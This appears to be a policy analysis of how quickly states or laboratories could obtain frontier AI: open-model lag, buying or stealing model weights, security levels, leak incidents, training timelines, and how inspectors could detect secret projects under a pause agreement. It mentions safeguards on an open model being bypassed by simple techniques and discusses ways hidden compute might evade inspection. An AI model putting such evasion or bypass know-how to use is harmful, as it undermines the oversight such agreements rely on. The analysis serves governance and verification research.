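Even a model that is half a year behind can be very useful. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, in April and restricted access to it. GLM-5.3 came out in August, and simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in the researchers' tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI also found that the model could write working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each.

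Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Some developers may have trained on the public questions or chosen their methods to suit them. A government that wants a model for its own unusual work can therefore expect a lag closer to eight to ten months. All these comparisons also leave out models that the leading companies have finished but not released.

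### Buying a model or receiving one

Most customers of the leading AI companies buy access to a model rather than its weights, so the developer can cut them off. A buyer that wants to be sure of keeping the model needs a copy of the weights.

A developer in financial trouble might sell its model. A deal like Microsoft's with Inflection suits a buyer best, since it also brings the staff who know how to improve the model. A successful developer has less reason to sell, because the buyer could compete with it or let the weights leak. The developer's government might also object. The United States has already used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models, and could presumably try to stop a sale of weights.

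Governments can also give weights to each other. A state with a frontier company could order it to hand over a model and then pass the file to an ally, much as the Soviet Union helped China with its atomic bomb. The ally would have a frontier model within weeks, with no training run to detect, but it would depend on the donor for the next version.

### Theft and security levels

RAND's report defines five security levels, each of which should stop a more capable class of attacker as well as all the weaker ones.

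| Level | Strongest attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The leading companies do not seem to have reached SL5, the highest level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to get there. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, now warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources than a state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to specify what SL5 would require of a data centre. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy aimed to protect the weights of its strongest models from most attackers, but not from state programmes that specifically target the company.

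Companies have been reducing the number of places where they keep weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops. The speaker expected companies to keep weights only in data centres in future. The size of the weights also helps defenders, because a company can more easily notice or block someone copying terabytes than someone copying a short document.

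An attacker can try more than once. RAND's experts rated the chance that a single operation would succeed, and RAND notes that the combined chance is higher across many operations. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, for example, 20 independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). The ratings are also for theft by a foreign attacker. RAND thinks companies would find it significantly harder to protect weights in a country whose intelligence services act against organisations located there.

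The publicly known incidents have been fairly mild. RAND counts one clear case and one arguable case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta gave approved researchers its first Llama model in February 2023, and copies were on the open internet by early March. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a model approaching GPT-4's performance had leaked, and blamed a customer's employee.

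In April 2026, a small group began using Claude Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected (The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*), and there is no sign that the group copied the weights. The group could use the model only until Anthropic cut off its access, but with a copy of the weights it could have kept using the model indefinitely.

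All three leaks began with people outside the company who had some legitimate access, so a developer that shares a model with customers and contractors also takes on their security problems. The short list of known cases is weak evidence that states have stolen nothing. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public, and such intrusions often go undiscovered for years.

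### From file to working service

Someone with the right servers can run a popular open model on the day they download it, because free programs such as SGLang already support it. Unless the thief of a stolen model also has the developer's code, engineers would have to reconstruct the architecture and write software to run it, and a small mistake could make the model worse without stopping it from working. A model from a company that uses Google's TPUs would also need new kernels to run on Nvidia's chips.

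The following times are rough estimates for a competent team of 10 to 20 engineers with chips already running.

| What the team has | First useful answers | Reliable service for thousands of users |
|---|---|---|
| Open model and Nvidia chips | Hours to days | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Stolen closed model, Nvidia chips and no code | 1 to 4 weeks | 1 to 3 months |
| Stolen closed model, unfamiliar chips and no code | 1 to 3 months | 3 to 6 months |

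Even the slowest of these takes much less time than the 15 to 19 months well-funded companies took to approach the frontier. The team is also less than a tenth the size of one needed to train a frontier model, and none of its members needs to have led a large training run.

The number of chips then limits how much the holder can do with the model. Two servers are enough for a small intelligence unit or a group of hackers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could run about 6,250 copies of Ergo and serve about 1.8 million agents at once, which could do a lot of work for an army or a research programme. This limit is loosening. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state with few GPUs, such as Russia, could not make money by selling access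 to a stolen model, because OpenAI could serve customers more cheaply. Such a state would more likely keep the model for its own use.

The holder can also adapt the model. Engineers in Shenzhen needed only about 1,000 Huawei chips to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro further. A government could teach a model its own language, documents and tools with perhaps 1% of the chips needed for a frontier run. It could also use the model's answers to train smaller models, a process called distillation, without a foreign company watching for it.

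### What the file leaves out

Having a model's weights is not enough to know how to make a better one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that a company's methods are scattered across its code, documents, messages, experimental systems and employees. They are also harder to keep secret than weights, since someone can reveal an important idea in a short conversation. A thief who took only the weights would still lack the data mix, the practice tasks, the record of failed experiments and the people who ran them.

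Even continuing the original training run would be awkward. A full checkpoint includes the training software's running records as well as the model's weights. By Foreman's figures, a full checkpoint for a model the size of Ergo would take up about 13 terabytes, while the 8-bit file that people run takes up 1.1 terabytes. Someone with only the smaller file can still train the model further, because the software can build up new records, but they have to choose new settings and find suitable data.

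The model soon falls behind if nobody improves it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 in the month after its release just because time passed. Epoch AI found that the best open models since January 2026 had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on its general index of ability, which implies that the frontier rises by about two points a month. Its scores for OpenAI's models suggest a slower pace, since GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored 8 points higher. At those rates, a stolen model that nobody improved would be 8 points behind after four to eight months.

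The thief's advantage over everyone else could be brief. If open models stay three to seven months behind closed ones, anyone could download a model as good as the stolen one three to seven months after the closed version came out. The lead would be longer if the thief stole an unreleased model, or one with unusual skills that open developers were slow to match.

An agreement to stop frontier training would change this calculation, because a stolen model would no longer become outdated. A state that stole the world's best model on the day of the agreement would still have the best model two years later if everyone else complied. If the agreement also stopped developers from publishing new weights, other countries could not catch up by downloading them. Protecting existing weights would therefore matter more during a pause than before it.

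### Stolen bomb designs and stolen weights

Spies and smugglers have shortened several nuclear programmes without supplying a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two, but Soviet engineers still had to build a reactor and produce the plutonium. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a warhead design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but had made no weapons-grade uranium when it gave up its programme in 2003.

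A stolen training recipe is the closest AI equivalent of a stolen bomb design. A builder with 100,000 H100s and a rival's complete recipe might save most of the six to twelve months it would otherwise spend on experiments, but it would still need 334 days of computing to match GPT-6 Astra. Leaked methods would also help with later models, so they are more valuable than weights to a builder with plenty of chips. RAND has therefore proposed five security levels for methods too, matched to the same five classes of attacker.

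Stolen weights are more like a finished bomb, since the compute needed to train the model has already been used. The comparison is imperfect because the thief can copy the weights but needs chips to run them, and the model soon falls behind newer ones. Inspectors can also detect a theft of nuclear material by measuring what remains. After a theft of weights, the company still has its own copy, so unless it notices the intrusion, other governments may not find out until someone uses the model.

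## Adding up the full interval

A builder that starts with nothing but chips has to hire a team, get the cluster working, collect data, test a recipe, do the final run and post-train the result. Some of these steps have to follow one another and others can happen side by side. A simple model of the whole job is:

full interval = hiring + the longest of (cluster and software, data, recipe experiments) + final run + post-training

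Different people can do the three steps in brackets at the same time, so the total time is less than the sum of the three. Suppose the cluster and software take six months, the data nine and the experiments twelve. The steps would take 27 months if done one after another, but three teams working in parallel would finish in twelve. The experiments are the critical path in this example, which is project managers' term for the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. Cutting them to ten months would bring the final run forward by two months, while using AI agents to cut the data work from nine months to six would save no time.

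Work done beforehand shortens only the step it belongs to, so it may not shorten the total. A state that already has all its data saves no time if the experiments take longer than collecting the data would have. A state that already has a team, however, skips the whole hiring step.

The formula is simplified in two ways. Large experiments need a working cluster, so a builder with untested chips has to add the testing time to the time its experiments take. The formula also puts hiring first, although contractors can test a cluster while the builder recruits.

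### Four builders with the same chips

No published source gives totals for this model, so the totals below are rough estimates based on the evidence on clusters, data, recipes and staff. The first three builders each have 100,000 H100s and want to do a training run the size of Grok 4's, which has a chip-only breakout time of 5.5 months at 35% utilisation. The fourth has obtained a finished model. All times are in months.

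| Step | Experienced laboratory | Second-tier laboratory | State starting fresh | State with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0 | 0–3 | 3–12 | 0 |
| Longest preparation | 0.5–3 | 3–9 | 9–18 | 0.5–6 |
| Final run | 5.5–6.9 | 5.5–9.2 | 5.5–9.6 | 0 |
| Post-training | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 0 |
| Full interval (rounded) | 7–12 | 10–24 | 19–43 | 0.5–6 |

The experienced laboratory diverts chips that were serving customers. It needs a couple of weeks to check its recipe, or three months if it has rented the chips out and has to give 90 days' notice. The high figure for its final run assumes that failures leave the cluster productive only 80% of the time.

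The second-tier laboratory, like Reflection and the Emirati institutes, has trained models well below frontier size. The low estimate for its preparation time assumes the same proportions as Marin's Delphi runs, so the smaller runs would take about three months of cluster time. The high estimate allows for failed experiments or building specialised practice environments. The final run could take 9.2 months if the laboratory achieved only 21% utilisation, as Reflection did.

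The state starting fresh has a building, power and Nvidia chips, but no team. Open recruitment might take three months and secret recruitment a year. The state then needs three to six months to make the cluster reliable and six to twelve for experiments. If contractors tested the cluster during recruitment, the total would fall by three to six months.

A state that already has the weights needs two weeks to set up a reliable service with a popular open model. It might need six months for a stolen closed model that has to run on unfamiliar chips without the developer's code. Neither figure includes the time needed to steal a model, which no one can predict.

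Each low total assumes that everything goes well and each high total that everything goes slowly, so most real cases should fall in between. The low total for the fresh state is close to the 15 to 19 months that well-funded companies took. This match is only a weak check on the estimate, since some of the inputs come from the same companies.

More chips shorten some steps much more than others. Increasing the cluster from 100,000 to 500,000 H100s cuts the chip-only breakout time from 5.5 months to 1.1, and the experienced laboratory could then finish in 2.6 to 6.4 months. The fresh state's experiments would shrink to two to four months, but it would still need 10 to 27 months in total because it must also recruit, test the cluster and post-train the model. At the low end of the estimates, the fresh state's full interval is about three times the breakout time with 100,000 chips and nine times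 with 500,000. Breakout time therefore understates the full interval most for an inexperienced builder with a very large cluster.

These totals are for a fixed amount of compute. If frontier training runs grow threefold a year, they will be about five times larger when the fresh state finishes if it takes 19 months, and about 50 times larger if it takes 43.

### How fast a follower catches a leader that stops

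Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, approaches the problem from the other end, by asking how long a country can stop before a rival overtakes it. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a follower that is six months behind and improves in two ways. Its own research adds some ability each month. It also learns from the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If own research adds a steady amount a, and diffusion closes a share δ of a gap G, then:

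catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

Diffusion slows as the follower closes the gap, so the last stretch is slow. In the full version of the model, where computing capacity doubles every six months and AI speeds up research, the follower takes 12 months to make up its six-month lag. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

A follower with as much compute as the leader, relying entirely on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. It needs less than six months because clusters have grown since the leader did the same work.

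Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The 81% follows from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both assumptions that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. With the same catch-up time, the simpler formula would put diffusion's share at 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag. The model also assumes that the follower already has a working research programme and that the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering, so it fits a second-tier laboratory in the near future much better than a ministry with a new cluster.

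In the model, if both countries stop improving their AI systems but keep adding chips, a secret programme that starts later in the pause will run faster. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of pause and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover cheating would be quick enough at first but too slow a year later.

The four-builder estimates follow the same pattern. If the experienced laboratory's cluster doubled every six months, after two years the 5.5-month final run would take about ten days. The whole job would take a little under two months at best, nearly all of it preparation and post-training. An agreement that let chip stocks grow would therefore lose most of the warning time that comes from computing and would depend mainly on the time needed for preparation and post-training.

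Faster detection costs money. In Gan's main example, both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating until almost 19 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for it until nearly month 32. Deterrence in this example requires only a 32% chance of catching cheating in time, since cheating also puts the benefits of the agreement at risk. But Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and a government relying on that threshold would have to accept a 68% chance that an attempt to cheat would succeed.

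### How much a secret project could do

The AI Futures Project published its own proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to monitor each other's data centres and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The plan depends on secret projects having too few chips to build superintelligence first.

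An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that progress keeps speeding up. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in its list of open research questions, gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so the same cut would make research only 3.2 times slower.

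The gap between these assumptions matters a great deal for a small project. Suppose a secret project has 1% of the leaders' research compute. If every tenfold cut in compute slows research sixfold, the project would need 36 years to make the progress the leaders make in one. On Gan's assumption, it would need ten years. Neither source tests its assumption on a project that small.

A reader's comment on the list of open questions quotes the plan's estimate of how much AI compute China could hide. If China began a competent effort a year before the agreement, it could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of the diversion. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

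Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so the same shares of that stock would be 20,000 to 280,000. At 35% utilisation, 280,000 H100-equivalents could complete a Grok 4-sized run in 60 days, while 20,000 would need well over two years. The scenario forecasts many more chips worldwide by the time of the agreement. Its median estimate for the secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project.

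*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, puts the hidden share at 1.5%. Alexander says the AI Futures Project calculates that a project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. This can be true even if the same chips could pass a treaty threshold of 10^26 FLOP within weeks, because the project could train a model the size of today's best much sooner than it could reach superintelligence.

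Past chip smuggling suggests the diversion estimate could be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Even the low figure is about 1.4% of all chips sold, which is the top of the AI Futures Project's range. But the smugglers were evading ordinary export controls, which are much weaker than the joint inspections in Plan A. Indictments and press investigations have also revealed nearly 300,000 of these chips, so not all of them would count as hidden.

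### What inspectors can see

| Step | What outsiders might notice | Lawful under a limit on training size? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Job changes, approaches to candidates | Yes |
| Cluster | Chip orders, buildings, power use | Yes |
| Software | Very little | Yes |
| Data | Large purchases, heavy use of rivals' models | Mostly |
| Recipe experiments | Chip use, if monitored | Yes, below the limit |
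| Final run | Weeks or months of heavy chip use, worse service for customers | No |
| Post-training | Chip use that partly resembles serving customers | Depends on how the agreement counts it |

The cluster is the easiest part to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones.

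Sales records can also help. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million would be enough for 45 clusters of 100,000 chips. Many belong to known smaller companies, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

A builder willing to train for longer can use a smaller cluster. An agreement may encourage this by slowing progress, which makes long runs more worthwhile. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, finds that the longest sensible run is about two years if methods improve by 50% a year and chips by 6%. At today's faster rates of improvement, it is well under a year.

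Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s, drawing 32 MW, could perform 10^27 FLOP in those two years. This assumes constant uptime and implies that the chips run at about 80% of their peak 16-bit speed. At a more realistic 35%, the builder would need about 45,000 chips and 72 MW. Only about 50 American industrial sites use enough electricity to hide even the 32 MW load, so inspectors could visit them all. The builder could instead spread the chips over many small sites, but Parshall argues that electricity records would expose most sites with their own meters.

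Hidden clusters also need repairs. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hands-on maintenance is the main obstacle to running 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. A secret site on land would also need technicians, any of whom could reveal it.

Researchers are fewer and easier to identify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. The draft agreement, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would check on these researchers through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten found that only two of eight proposals for AI agreements would monitor where researchers work. The other six could miss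 the earliest sign that a state without an AI company had started a project, which might appear a year or more before the final training run.

Data centre inspectors have to tell forbidden training from permitted work. Parshall cites research showing that training and serving users produce different patterns of power use. Reinforcement learning would probably be harder to recognise, since most of the chips it uses generate answers just as they would for customers. Alexander thinks suitable monitoring equipment could be ready in one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a slightly more cautious estimate, that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A government that waited for an agreement before developing this equipment could spend the first year or more of the agreement without it.

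### Why pausing the final run gains little time

An agreement that bans only large training runs leaves companies' staff, code and data in place. An experienced laboratory could still produce a Grok 4-sized model in seven months with 100,000 chips, or in less than three months with 500,000. A state starting fresh could lawfully hire a team, collect data and run small experiments until it could produce one nearly as quickly.

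A lower limit combined with controls on research would leave less room for this. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Their ban would outlaw a trial run the size of GPT-4's, at about 2×10^25 FLOP, and the largest of the smaller runs a builder would want before attempting 10^27. Their draft also restricts research into better training methods. Over several years, these rules might erode the skills of experienced teams, though companies could still run existing models and would keep some of their engineers.

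The draft leaves chips in use under supervision, and Scher and colleagues accept that this could make breakout too quick for others to stop. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, but people would then lose most of the AI services they use today. Leaving the chips running is a reasonable compromise only if inspectors can act within months.

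Plan A, by contrast, adds computing capacity while slowing the discovery of new methods. In its list of open questions, the AI Futures Project credits Tom Davidson with the objection that this piles up "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, companies could quickly turn all that capacity to research they had been forbidden to do. The group replies that methods leak to secret projects much more easily than chips do, so letting lawful projects grow through chips keeps them ahead. This reply addresses cheating by a small hidden project, but not Davidson's worry about a large, open breakdown. The group also suggests working out a version of the plan that limits computing instead.

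### Whether to count uncertain delays as warning

The estimate for a state starting from scratch runs from 19 to 43 months. But outsiders cannot see how much the state has already prepared, which is also why Zhang and Albright could disagree so widely about Iran. A state that looked two years away could also steal a model and have it running within weeks. A cautious official might therefore count none of the time needed for hiring, data or experiments as warning time.

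There is a further difficulty, which is that a delay gives no warning unless somebody notices it. The relevant sum is:

warning time = time left when outsiders notice − time they need to respond

Suppose governments need two months to respond. If they notice the fresh state's project when recruitment begins, they have 16.5 months to spare on the low estimates. If they notice only when the final run starts, the year of preparation has already passed and they have 4.5 months to spare, the same as with an experienced laboratory at that stage.

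But ignoring these delays would also be a mistake. The chip-only figure is also uncertain, since the same run takes 167 days at 35% utilisation and 293 at 20%. The high and low estimates for the experienced laboratory differ by about the same factor. Beginners do need extra time, and even companies that could hire some of the world's best engineers took at least 15 months to get near the frontier. If inspectors treated a ministry with new chips as if it were OpenAI, they would spend as much effort on a builder two years from finishing as on one that could finish in a few months.

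A sensible rule is to count the time a step takes only if the builder could not have completed that step unnoticed. Building a large cluster usually counts. Hiring counts if inspectors track researchers and the state has no AI company from which to move a team. Writing software, collecting data and testing training recipes mostly don't count, because builders can do them quietly or lawfully in advance. The final training run and post-training count for every builder whose chips are under observation.

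An experienced laboratory with 500,000 H100s would need 2.6 months by the low estimate, including two weeks of preparation that inspectors might miss. If governments need a month to agree on a response, inspectors have about five weeks from the start of the final run to recognise and report it.
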